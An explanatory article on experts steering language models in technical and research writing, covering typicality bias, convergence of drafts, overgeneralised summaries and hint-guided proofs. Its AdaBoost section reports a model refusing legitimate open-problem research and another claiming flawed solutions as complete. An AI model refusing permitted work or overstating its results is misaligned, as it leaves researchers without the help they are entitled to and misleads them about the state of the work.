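# Expert-in-the-loop use of AI in technical and research writing

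## What expert-in-the-loop writing is

In expert-in-the-loop writing, a subject expert produces a technical document with a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and does more than approve its output. The expert may set up the task, redirect the draft while the model writes, or check the finished text, and many do all three. Engineers work this way on test reports, software developers on documentation, researchers on papers, and mathematicians on proofs.

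A current AI model can write fluent prose on almost any technical subject within seconds, but fluency is weak evidence that the content is right. This is a reason to involve an expert, because readers of technical documents usually act on the content, for example by sizing a bolt, repeating an experiment or citing a theorem. It is harder to determine where in the process the expert should be involved and how much that helps.

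### The documents in question

Technical writing includes documentation, reports, research papers and proofs. *DOLOMITES*, a collection published in 2025 by Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues, maps what experts write at work. It contains 519 tasks from 25 fields, filtered from those that 266 experts described from their own jobs. Each expert had formal education in the field and at least three years of work experience, and explained the task's objective, procedure, input and output as if to a novice. For example, a biologist develops a protocol for a toxicity assay, an engineer writes the instructions for a radioactive experiment, a physicist writes the design specifications for a pump, and a lawyer writes a petition against a decision. A few tasks, such as writing lyrics for a game's soundtrack, are not technical writing on any definition.

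Every task had to require expertise, recur at least every few months and take between half an hour and a few days. The collection therefore includes parts of research papers, such as a study protocol or a short literature review, but not whole papers, which take months. Three other experts from the same field reviewed each task. They judged about 76% of the tasks likely to come up in their field, and about 61% to need between one hour and seven days. When asked whether they would want an AI system to propose a first version for experts to validate and improve, about 62% were interested and another 32% were open to trying it.

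### How a language model produces a draft

A language model is a program that, given a stretch of text, computes how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is. It picks one, appends it and computes again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". No term in the product represents whether a statement is true. The method works as well as it does because true statements are often probable.

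The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust through training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey of the field, describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers run the model over a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the weights when its output is wrong. In post-training, they refine the model. People evaluate its answers, and developers use those evaluations as a reward to adjust the weights toward the kinds of answers people prefer, which is one reason model drafts are so similar. For mathematics and code, developers can also reward answers that a program has verified, but most sentences in a technical report can't be verified this way.

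A prompt is the input a user gives. The context is everything the model can draw on when it writes the next word: the prompt, the earlier conversation, any attached documents and the draft so far. An ordinary conversation doesn't change the model's weights, so a user influences a finished model almost entirely through the context. An expert's knowledge can't affect the draft until the expert writes it down.

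An agent is a model with tools and a goal. It can search the web, open files, run code and take many steps with little supervision. On a writing task, an agent gathers much of its own context, and the expert may never have seen the sources it used. This matters because models hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact, including citations to works that do not exist.

### Before the draft, during it and after it

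An expert can frame the document before the draft, steer the model during it, and review the result afterward. Framing means deciding what the document has to settle, for whom, from which sources and by what method. Steering means changing what the model writes by giving it knowledge, sources, constraints, a method or objections. Review means testing whether the claims hold up and whether anything is missing. Framing and steering overlap, since a constraint affects the model through its context whether the expert gives it in the first message or the tenth.

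The division goes back to Linda Flower and John Hayes, who in 1981 modelled writing as planning, turning plans into sentences, and reviewing, with writers going back and forth among the three. In *CoWriter*, Amar, Lieber and colleagues (2026) built a writing agent on that model and on later research into writing teams. It leads the author through seven steps: defining the goal, brainstorming, outlining, drafting, reviewing and revising, copy-editing, and a final review. A separate agent does the final review. It reads the document, the stated goal and, where needed, the sources, but not the conversation that produced the text. A reviewer who has followed the whole discussion tends to share its assumptions.

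Bengio and colleagues define "human in the loop" as an arrangement in which people review and approve a system's actions before it executes them. An expert in the loop can not only approve or reject the work but also replace the question, supply missing data or discard the method. In practice, experts can end up only approving. Amar and colleagues complain that the usual chat window beside a document reduces authors to rather passive supervision, and people are prone to follow automated output without checking it enough (automation bias).

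Copy-editing changes the wording but not the claims. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a machine-learning paper, discloses that a model helped with rephrasing, grammar and flow, but not with the ideas, method or analysis. When a person instead copy-edits a model's claims, the result may look like collaboration, but any errors of substance remain. Fully automatic writing is the extreme case, in which nobody who knows the subject intervenes at all.

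Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai from April and May 2026. At every level of stakes, people most often reworked the output substantially. They used it unchanged in 21% of the most trivial tasks and 13% of the high-stakes ones. In 72% of conversations the human led and the AI assisted. These figures cover consumers of every kind, though, and a person can lead a conversation while knowing very little about its subject. A model also assigned the labels behind these figures, and the researchers tuned each labelling scheme by hand on only ten conversations.

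The second half of the DOLOMITES project provides evidence about experts in particular. Malaviya and colleagues had Google's models of the time draft examples of the tasks from web sources, then had the experts who had contributed the tasks correct the drafts. About 85% of the drafts already followed the required structure, and the experts judged most of them probably or definitely correct, but many lacked depth. In a sample of 100 corrected drafts, the experts had added facts in 88, changed facts in 65, deleted facts in 20 and rewritten for style in 76. The average text grew by about half. Those models are several generations old and the exact rates will have changed, but the kind of work the experts did is still informative. They spent much of their effort on content, especially on adding what was missing.

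### An invented example: the aluminium bracket

In an invented example, a designer asks a model for a short note on whether an aluminium bracket will survive its machine's vibration. The bracket is made of 6061, a common structural alloy with a tensile strength of 290 megapascals (MPa, a unit of stress). The vibration swings the stress in the metal between plus and minus 120 MPa, 20 times a second. The model writes that metals have an endurance limit, a stress below which they withstand any number of load cycles. It puts this limit at about half the tensile strength, here 145 MPa, and concludes that the bracket will last indefinitely because 120 is less than 145.

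The arithmetic is right, but the rule is the usual one for steel, and aluminium alloys have no distinct endurance limit. Enough cycles will break them even at modest stress, so engineers quote a fatigue strength for a stated number of cycles, often 500 million. For this alloy, that strength is near 100 MPa. At 20 cycles a second, the bracket reaches 500 million cycles in about 290 days of continuous running. Its stress is well above the fatigue strength, so one should expect it to crack before then.

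An expert at the first position could prevent the error by adding two sentences to the prompt, telling the model to treat the alloy as having no endurance limit and to work from the attached fatigue data for the required number of cycles. At the second position, the expert reads the outline and objects to the heading "Endurance limit". The model then rewrites the calculation, which reverses the conclusion. At the third position, the expert has the finished note and looks up the alloy's fatigue data. That lookup is an external check because it tests a claim against something established independently of the model and the conversation, which asking the same model whether it is sure would not do.

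The note's second fault is that it never mentions the bracket's bolt holes. Published fatigue values come from smooth test pieces, but bolt holes concentrate stress and lower the safe load further. Someone who verifies the note sentence by sentence will not find this omission, because there is no sentence about the holes to check. A copy-editor would miss both faults, and a busy approver quite possibly would too.

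### Three skills that pass for one

Catching the bracket error takes domain knowledge, in this case about aluminium. Getting a good note out of a model takes a different skill, which includes knowing to put the fatigue data in the context. Checking is a third ability, the practice of looking up a number even when it already seems right.

Some evidence supports the gap between the first two. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) separately estimated 667 people's ability to solve problems alone and with an AI, using a statistical model that infers ability from performance on problems of varying difficulty. The two abilities were distinct. People who were better at inferring what others think did better with the AI, but no better alone. The data come from benchmark problems, so the result applies to long documents only by analogy. The ethnographic study *Key Considerations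 for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes the same gap among domain experts who were helping to design criteria for a model that grades text. They had the subject knowledge but struggled to see how the system applied it. They began to understand the grader's role only when the developers showed them sample scores with explanations.

The case for treating checking as a third skill rests more on argument than on measurement. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) points to professionals in adjacent fields, who may know enough to discuss a model's output confidently but too little to evaluate the reasoning behind it. A steel specialist reading the bracket note, for example, would recognise the rule about half the tensile strength and trust the note more because of it.

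Research often treats checking as part of a broader "AI literacy", which makes it hard to study. Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, use the term for skills ranging from writing good prompts to judging the answers critically. They had 85 people look for household energy savings with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and grouped them by domain knowledge and by AI literacy. Only 1 of 20 measures differed between the groups (p = 0.037), and 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold produce one such result on average by chance alone. The researchers suggest that the model levelled out differences in expertise, but the experiment is weak evidence for this because participants rated their own knowledge and literacy. Such ratings can be poor measures. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students'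 ratings of their own AI competence predicted neither how they managed their use of a model nor how well they did on a science task.

### Counting what a reviewer catches

Two numbers describe how well a person or program finds errors. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of the errors in a text that the checker finds. Precision is the share of the flagged passages that are errors.

Suppose a report makes 200 claims and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer flags 8 claims, of which 6 are wrong and 2 are correct. The detection rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and 4 errors stay in the report. The precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%.

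Judging a reviewer by detection rate or precision alone can be misleading. A reviewer who flags all 200 claims has a detection rate of 100% but a precision of 5%, and the flags don't show which claims are wrong. Precision also falls as drafts improve. If only 2 of the 200 claims in a better draft are wrong, a reviewer who detects 60% of errors will find 1.2 of them on average and still raise about 2 false alarms, so precision drops to a little over a third. The reviewer is no worse, but most of the flags now waste time, and a reader who learns this may stop taking them seriously.

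Computing the detection rate requires knowing how many errors a text contains, which nobody knows in ordinary work. Researchers therefore plant errors in one or have specialists list the errors beforehand, and only those errors count towards the rate. If the list covers only the claims on the page, a reviewer of the bracket note can score 100% without considering the bolt holes.

The bracket note leaves three questions open. Why does a model's draft tend toward the typical answer, in this case the rule for steel? What makes a draft depart from that answer, and when is departing from it a mistake? Who catches the remaining errors: the expert, a colleague, software, or nobody?

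## Why model drafts converge on the typical answer

Convergence is the drift of model-assisted texts toward the same wording, the same ideas or the majority view. Part of it comes from the pre-training text, and part from the people who rate a model's answers afterwards. The rule misapplied in the bracket note is an example of the first. Much of what people write about metal fatigue concerns steel, so "about half the tensile strength" is a probable continuation of "endurance limit".

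### Style, ideas and the majority view

Convergence of style affects word choice and the shape of sentences. Two reports can sound identical and still recommend different alloys.

People can notice convergence of ideas only by comparing drafts from different users. If a hundred engineers ask a model how to quieten a gearbox and most of them get the same three suggestions, each engineer may be well served, but together they consider fewer options than they would have without the model.

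Convergence toward the majority view affects what a text claims. The draft takes the position most writing on the subject takes and leaves out special cases and minority findings. Only a reader who knows the special case can spot this in a single draft, as in the bracket note.

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review evidence that models homogenize language, perspective and reasoning in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*. They trace all three effects to next-word prediction and to training data that over-represent some languages and cultures, so the typical answer that drafts drift toward is not neutral. They also describe a feedback loop in which people absorb the models' phrasing and write more like them. They worry that step-by-step prompting favours linear, explicit argument over intuitive or associative thinking. Most of the perspectives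 they discuss are cultural and political, though. There is less evidence that models pull a draft toward the majority view within a technical field than that they homogenize style and ideas.

Researchers also measure style and ideas differently. For style, they count words and parts of speech. For ideas, they often use embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Embeddings also reflect tone and register, so a change in them can be partly a change in style. Researchers also can't tell from varied vocabulary alone whether the ideas have stayed varied.

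### Where sameness is right

A sum has one correct answer, so a model should give everyone the same one. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) therefore ask which differences between two answers a user would find meaningful. They call such differences functional diversity. Which differences count depends on the task, and they distinguish eight kinds of task.

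| Kind of task | Example | What may usefully differ |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Which correct answer |
| Random choice | The roll of an imaginary die | The option picked |
| Problem with a verifiable solution | How many divisors 196 has | The method, but not the result |
| Open problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The solution strategy |
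| Encyclopedic question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Elements such as genre or theme |
| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint |

A technical report usually contains several of these tasks. In the bracket note, converting 500 million cycles into days has one correct answer. Estimating the bracket's life is a problem an engineer can solve in more than one way, and a second method can expose a mistake in the first. Deciding what to do about the bracket is a design question, since the designer could thicken it, change the alloy or damp the vibration. Convergence does the most harm here, because a draft that offers only the usual fix gives the designer no reason to consider the others.

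Asking a model for variety without saying what should vary can produce wrong answers. Jain and colleagues ran 344 prompts through five models and collected five answers per prompt for each way of asking. For questions with one correct answer, higher randomness settings and general requests for diverse answers produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. When the prompt stated what should vary for that kind of task, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet consistently gave one answer. On mathematics problems, general requests did not produce different methods, while task-specific requests produced two or three.

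Labels based on the taxonomy matched human judgment well where the researchers tested them. Twenty-two people labelled pairs of answers as "same" or "different", and models that applied the taxonomy matched the majority label better than word counts or embeddings did. They left mathematical problem-solving out of the test because the annotators lacked the background for it. The task-specific method also depends on the model recognising the kind of task. Commercial models did this about 85% of the time, and open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) about half the time.

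### How ratings favour typical text

A base model, which has only gone through pre-training, already gives the steel rule a high probability. Post-training can raise it further. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to typicality bias. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so they favour typical answers when they rate a model's output, and training amplifies that preference. The result is mode collapse, in which a model keeps returning the most probable answer (the mode) although it could produce many others.

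The argument is short enough to follow in full. Write P₀(y) for the probability that the base model gives to an answer y, and q(y) for the answer's true quality. The assumption is that raters reward quality plus a bonus for typicality:

reward(y) = q(y) + α · log P₀(y)

The number α is the strength of the bias. If α is zero, raters care only about quality. If it is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward. (The full version includes a noise term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels out.)

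Developers don't simply maximise the reward, because a model trained that way can drift into strange text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

average reward − β · KL(P ‖ P₀)

Here P is the tuned model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its probabilities have moved from those of the base model. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. The larger β is, the less the ratings can move the tuned model away from the base model.

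This problem has a known exact solution, in which the sign ∝ means "proportional to" (one rescales the results so that they add up to 1):

P(y) ∝ P₀(y) · exp(reward(y) / β)

Inserting the biased reward turns the typicality bonus into an extra power of P₀, because exp((α/β) · log P₀) equals P₀ raised to the power α/β. The tuned model is then

P(y) ∝ P₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(y) / β)

Any positive α makes the power greater than 1, and a power greater than 1 widens the gap between probable and improbable answers.

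If the base model gives three equally good answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the last factor is the same for all three and cancels. When α equals β, the power is 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The most likely answer has become more likely, and the other two less likely, even though all three are equally good. The chance that two users who ask the same question get the same answer rises from 38% to 50%. At a power of 5, the probability of the most likely answer rises to about 92%.

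The formula also shows how much better a rarer answer must be to become as probable as the typical one. Under the base probabilities, the answer at 0.2 needs a quality advantage of about 0.92β to match the one at 0.5. With a power of 2, it needs twice that. Lowering β doesn't remove the problem, because it strengthens the influence of everything in the reward, including the bias.

To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset of model answers with human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating rose by 17 to 19 percentage points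 when the difference between its typicality and the other answer's went from one standard deviation below the mean to one above it.

That is good evidence for the direction of the effect, but weaker evidence for its size. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the test used the average per token (a word or piece of a word), so putting 0.57 into the exponent doesn't show how strongly a model collapses. A typical answer may also be clearer or better organised than an equally correct but less typical one, and preferring it for that reason isn't bias.

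In the derivation, typicality breaks ties between answers of equal quality. In technical text it can also favour a wrong answer, a consequence not drawn in the paper. A rater who knows little about aluminium can't tell the steel rule from the correct treatment, so the two notes seem equally good, and the rater may prefer the wrong one because it is more familiar. How often this happens depends on who does the rating and on how much of the training relies on ratings instead of answers that a program can verify.

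Typicality bias is also one of several causes. Zhang and colleagues add it to earlier explanations, which include the optimisation method, fine-tuning on example answers before the rating stage, and the rigid format of chat prompts. Mode collapse may also be less complete than the formula implies. Jain and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which functional diversity did not necessarily collapse during post-training, although earlier work had found that word-by-word variety falls.

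Replacing the human raters with a model is unlikely to help. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) summarises earlier work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models appear to prefer their own writing because they prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which writing it prefers as a judge. So an author who generates ten drafts and asks a model to pick the best may get the most typical of the ten.

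### Asking for the rarer answers

*Verbalized Sampling* is named after the remedy it proposes, which is a change to the prompt. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five, along with their probabilities. This should work because a collapsed model returns the most typical response to any prompt. When asked for one joke, it returns one particular joke, but when asked for several with probabilities, it returns a spread that can come close to the one the base model learned. The user can get less typical answers by asking only for those with a probability below, say, 0.1.

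The researchers tested this on 2025 models, mainly in creative writing. They used embeddings to score diversity on a scale where 100% means the answers have nothing in common. The score rose from 11.4 with a direct request to 21.9 with this prompt for poems, and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes. People who compared pairs of outputs also found them less alike. A Claude model rated the quality of the poems, and the average hardly changed (61.9 before, 61.0 after), but some models did worse. For example, GPT-4.1's score for stories fell from 59.7 to 54.5. More elaborate versions of the prompt did better on some tasks, and larger models gained more diversity than smaller ones.

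It is less clear how much the probabilities contribute. Asking for a plain list of jokes had already raised the diversity score to 58.8. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares prompts with and without a request for probabilities, measuring what share of the valid answers to simple questions a model covers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% when the prompt asked only for all answers and 87.2% when it also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered slightly more with probabilities, 93.8% compared with 92.4%. An author who wants alternatives can probably get most of the benefit by asking for several in one request.

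The more important limit in technical writing is that verbalized sampling brings up rarer answers without indicating which of them is right. The stated probability is itself generated text, and it estimates how likely the model is to produce an answer. Suppose the designer asks for five versions of the fatigue paragraph. One might correctly say that aluminium has no distinct endurance limit, at a stated probability of 0.08, and another might apply an irrelevant formula at 0.07. Nothing in the list shows which is correct. Zhang and colleagues found no loss of factual accuracy in their tests, so the method need not make a model less reliable, but someone must still be able to choose among the five candidates. An expert who already knows how the alloy behaves can skip the list and put that fact in the prompt.

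### Evidence from essays, reviews and papers

Convergence also occurs across models. Liwei Jiang and colleagues, in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), collected about 26,000 open-ended queries from real users and found that single models repeat themselves and different models give strikingly similar answers. In one example, 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time. The answers fell into two main groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Switching to another company's model therefore helps less than one might expect.

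Jain and colleagues object that this benchmark contains only questions where variety is welcome and that it measures variety with embeddings. They also found that telling models which creative elements to vary in the same task increased the spread of answers in embedding space 1.7-fold for GPT-4o and 3.5-fold for Claude 4 Sonnet.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined a different case, in which a person has written the text and the model only revises it. The study used 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each essay had a first draft, written feedback from an expert, and a second draft that the student wrote in response. The researchers gave three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) the same first drafts and feedback, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

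The students made small changes in different directions. The models made much larger ones, which moved the essays in a common direction in embedding space, into a region where no human essay lay. In a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and increased adjectives by 57 to 90%, whereas students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. Even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, the models removed 31 to 56% of the pronouns. Some of the common movement must reflect this more impersonal style, so the embedding maps alone don't prove that the arguments converged. The individual edits are better evidence that meaning changed too.

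In a second study, the same team had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five worked without a model, and 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. The share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among people who relied heavily on the model than among those who worked without one. The heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the group without a model.

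The lighter users are more relevant to experts. Twenty-eight of the 55 either did not use the model to write the essay or used it mostly for information and advice, and their essays stayed close to those written without a model. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that convergence depends on who writes the sentences. The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it, and people with firm opinions may have wanted less of its text.

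Similar shifts appear in documents by specialists. Detection software classed 21% of the peer reviews for the 2026 edition of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, as generated by a model. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and generated reviews of the same papers, using about 9,000 papers that had received both. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while generated reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility. Comments on reproducibility are reasonable, but if many reviews share the same priorities, authors lose some of the benefit of having several reviewers. According to the paper's abstract, generated reviews gave scores a full point higher, but the averages in the results section are 4.43 and 4.13, a difference of only 0.3. All these comparisons depend on the detection software having classified the reviews correctly.

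Writing with two AI assistants instead of one can reduce convergence. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had participants write short argumentative and creative essays with no model, with one general assistant, or with two assistants in specialised roles. Assistance improved the quality of the essays, and those written with two assistants kept more diversity of ideas than those written with one. The two assistants differed in both model and role, so it is unclear which difference helped. Participants also wrote on topics outside their expertise, and the minimum time per essay was five minutes.

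In a companion experiment on mathematics, where there is a right answer, using several AI personas instead of one made less difference. Some participants learned from a model acting as a tutor, and others from the tutor plus simulated classmates who made common mistakes. On a later test without help, the tutor-only group scored about 59% and the group with classmates about 65%, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.307).

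The strongest evidence against convergence comes from published research. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. Vocabulary became more varied, on measures that correct for text length, whereas it should have narrowed if models were flattening scientific prose. Sentence rhythm did not become more uniform either. Words that readers associate with AI, such as "delve", spiked around 2024 and then faded. Papers did begin to share more phrases, but the rise started in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and by 2026 the level was back to its historical norm. Words also grew longer and the papers became harder to read, a trend that Kosch and colleagues think models accelerated but did not start.

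These results conflict with the essay experiments less than they may seem to. The CHI analysis covers whole proceedings, which mix heavily assisted papers with papers written without a model. Liang and colleagues, whom the CHI analysis cites, estimated that at most 22% of computer-science papers showed signs of model use by late 2024. Conference authors also revise for months, and reviewers push back. The CHI analysis measured language, though, and a field could keep a rich vocabulary while its members pursued fewer ideas. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues, which found that scientists who use AI publish more and gain more citations, while the range of topics covered by science as a whole shrinks. Together, the evidence suggests that convergence is strong when a model writes or rewrites most of a short text, but that published papers do not yet show a lasting convergence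 of style.

### What a technical text loses

Losing the words that limit a claim harms a technical author more than a bland style does, and it can happen during an edit that looks harmless. In one of the essays from 2021, a student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh their drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Abdulhai and colleagues asked Claude Haiku to correct only the grammar. Haiku reversed the student's premise, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready and removed the "perhaps." The new version reads smoothly, and a hurried author could easily accept it.

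Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee measured this kind of loss in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts and looked for three changes that make a claim broader. Suppose a drug reduced pain in 41 of 60 patients in a trial. A summary can drop the numbers and refer to patients in general. It can change "reduced pain" to "reduces pain", which makes the result sound like a lasting fact. Or it can turn the result into a recommendation to use the drug.

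Even with prompts that asked for accuracy, DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison with summaries by people, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). If 20% of human summaries contained one, for example, that odds ratio would put the models at about 55%, which is less than three times as often. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. All ten models tested are now out of date, so these rates may not apply to current models, but the result is a reason not to assume that a newer model has solved the problem.

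Typicality bias is a plausible cause of the broader claims. "The drug reduces pain" is a more common kind of sentence than one with a sample size, a dose and a past tense, and a rater without the original paper at hand may well find it more helpful. However, Peters and Chin-Yee measured these claims but not their cause, and any summary has to leave something out. An omission matters to the reader if it changes the claim. In the bracket note, for example, leaving out "for 500 million cycles" makes a fatigue strength of 100 MPa read as a stress that the metal can bear forever. An author who gave the model a draft to edit can compare the two versions and put the phrase back, but an author checking a summary of someone else's paper has to return to the paper.

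## How domain knowledge changes what a model writes

A model writes a typical draft unless something in the context makes another answer more likely. An expert can often add that context in a sentence or two. Whether it works depends on what the expert says, and advice that sounds helpful sometimes changes only the tone.

### Steering as conditioning

Anything an expert adds to the context changes the model's probabilities and can change which answer comes out on top. Statisticians call this conditioning. Suppose x is the original request, k is the knowledge the expert adds, and y is a possible answer. The rules of probability then give

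P(y | x, k) ∝ P(y | x) · P(k | x, y)

The first factor is how likely the answer was before the expert added anything. The second is how likely the added knowledge is to appear alongside that answer. A model directly estimates how likely the answer is given that knowledge, and it needn't follow the rule exactly, but the rule helps explain why only some guidance works.

Suppose that, given the request for the bracket note, a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the steel rule and 0.1 to the correct treatment of aluminium. The expert then adds that 6061 has no endurance limit. If that sentence is 50 times as likely to appear with the correct treatment as with the steel rule, the weights become 0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 50, and the probability of the correct treatment rises to about 85%. A ratio of 9 would make the two answers equally likely. Typicality bias increases the ratio needed. If post-training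 has squared the original odds, it takes a ratio of 81 to make the two answers equally likely.

A request to "be accurate" fits both notes about equally well, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it barely changes the odds of the steel rule. Useful guidance has to favor one answer over the other, but a false statement from an unreliable source can steer a draft just as well as a true one.

### Naming a method or a reference

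Statisticians have documented several cases in which a little guidance turned a model's failed proof into a good one. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration*, gave research-level proof problems to GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the problems came from ongoing projects and had no public proof to copy. They describe four successes and four failures, and three of the successes needed guidance beyond the problem statement. They chose the cases to illustrate both outcomes, so the counts can't be used to estimate how often models succeed.

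One problem was to prove that a scaling parameter doesn't affect a measure of how strongly two variables tend to take extremely low values together. Given only the problem and its background, GPT-5.4 wrote a long, well-organised derivation with no obvious calculation errors. But it chose a technique that specialists rarely use for such problems and left out conditions that its steps required, so the proof didn't hold.

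The researchers then added two hints about method. The first was to take any two values of the parameter and show that the difference between the resulting quantities eventually falls below any chosen number ε. The second was to do this by adding and subtracting intermediate terms and bounding each piece separately. This time GPT-5.4 split the difference into three terms, bounded each by ε/3, stated the conditions and produced a correct proof.

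In a variation, the researchers replaced the hints with four keywords from the field, such as "extreme value theory", and asked the model to choose its own strategy. The model tried to squeeze the quantity between two others with the same limit, and again relied on assumptions it hadn't verified. The conditioning rule suggests this happened because keywords from a field are about as likely to appear beside a bad proof in that field as beside a good one.

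Citing papers can guide a model in the same way as naming a method. In another problem, the task was to find an upper bound on the prediction error of a procedure that uses data from one site to improve predictions at a second. Without guidance, the model produced a bound that was valid but so loose that it didn't show how the error depends on sample size and other quantities of interest. The researchers then named two papers and added a phrase about what to take from each, without reproducing any of their arguments. This time the model bounded only the one term that can't be calculated exactly and calculated the rest.

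A title can work this way only if the model already knows the paper or can look it up. For a company's unpublished fatigue tests, the expert would have to put the test report itself into the context.

### Stating constraints and ruling out routes

A model can fail to apply a constraint given in the prompt. Sun and colleagues asked a model whether three mathematical descriptions of privacy protection contain the same information when a program protects data by adding random noise. They specified in the prompt that the noise was symmetric around zero, which makes all three descriptions equivalent. The model instead answered for noise in general, where one description is weaker than the others. A one-sentence reminder about the symmetry corrected the error.

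Conventions in the literature can be hard to override with a prompt. In one genetics problem, researchers wanted the variance of a heritability estimator and treated gene effects as fixed, whereas most papers on that estimator treat them as random. Even when the prompt described the effects as fixed, the model went back to treating them as random and produced a plausible derivation of the wrong quantity. It got the right formula only after the prompt also told it not to assume random effects.

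Telling the model that the bracket's alloy has no endurance limit may not be enough. The designer might also have to explicitly forbid the rule for steel that estimates this limit as half the tensile strength. This requires knowing the field's habits as well as the alloy, because someone who doesn't know the rule wouldn't think to exclude it.

An expert can also rule out an approach after a model has started on it. *Bolzano* (Balko, Grebík and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name in which several AI agents attempt proofs in parallel and another agent checks them. The user can add instructions between rounds. One problem, from the theory of computation, concerned collisions, which are pairs of inputs that a function maps to the same output. The question was whether a class of problems that reduce to finding one collision also includes problems where a second search depends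 on the result of the first.

Bolzano suggested a suitable test problem and wrote a proof in four rounds, but the proof had flaws. The expert kept the test problem and replaced the analysis. The expert's instruction began "Discard the case analysis strategy" and then said to prove instead that the circuit under study almost certainly contains collisions that reveal nothing about the solution. Four rounds later, Bolzano had a mostly complete proof with minor typographical errors and no significant logical gaps. Because the instruction both ruled out one approach and supplied another, this case can't show which mattered more.

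Experts didn't steer every result this way. Balko and colleagues classify five of their eight results as essentially autonomous. That label is somewhat generous, because people selected the problems and a researcher had pointed out the direction of at least one of the five proofs. Still, models can evidently produce some research-level proofs with little or no steering once someone has posed the question.

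### The AdaBoost counterexample

*Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) describes in unusual detail a search that went the wrong way for some time. AdaBoost is a machine-learning algorithm that combines many weak classifiers into an accurate one. After each round, it gives more weight to the training examples that the latest classifier got wrong. In 2012, Cynthia Rudin, Robert Schapire and Ingrid Daubechies asked whether these weights always settle into a repeating cycle when the algorithm picks the best available classifier in every round.

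Wang first gave the problem to three models. Claude Opus 4.6 regularly refused to work on it because it recognised the problem as open, and the other models sometimes did too. Gemini Deep Think often claimed solutions with flaws that all three models could spot immediately. GPT-5.4 Pro made the most sophisticated attempts. Wang also urged a model to keep going until it had fully resolved the problem, but this led to no real progress. Encouragement adds no information about the problem, so there was no reason for it to lead to a better approach.

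In the next arrangement, GPT-5.4 Pro attempted proofs, while Claude read the accumulated attempts in a fresh conversation, summarised them and proposed directions. GPT-5.4 Pro tended to stick with a direction it had begun in its long conversations, whereas Claude, starting afresh each time, recommended changing direction far more readily.

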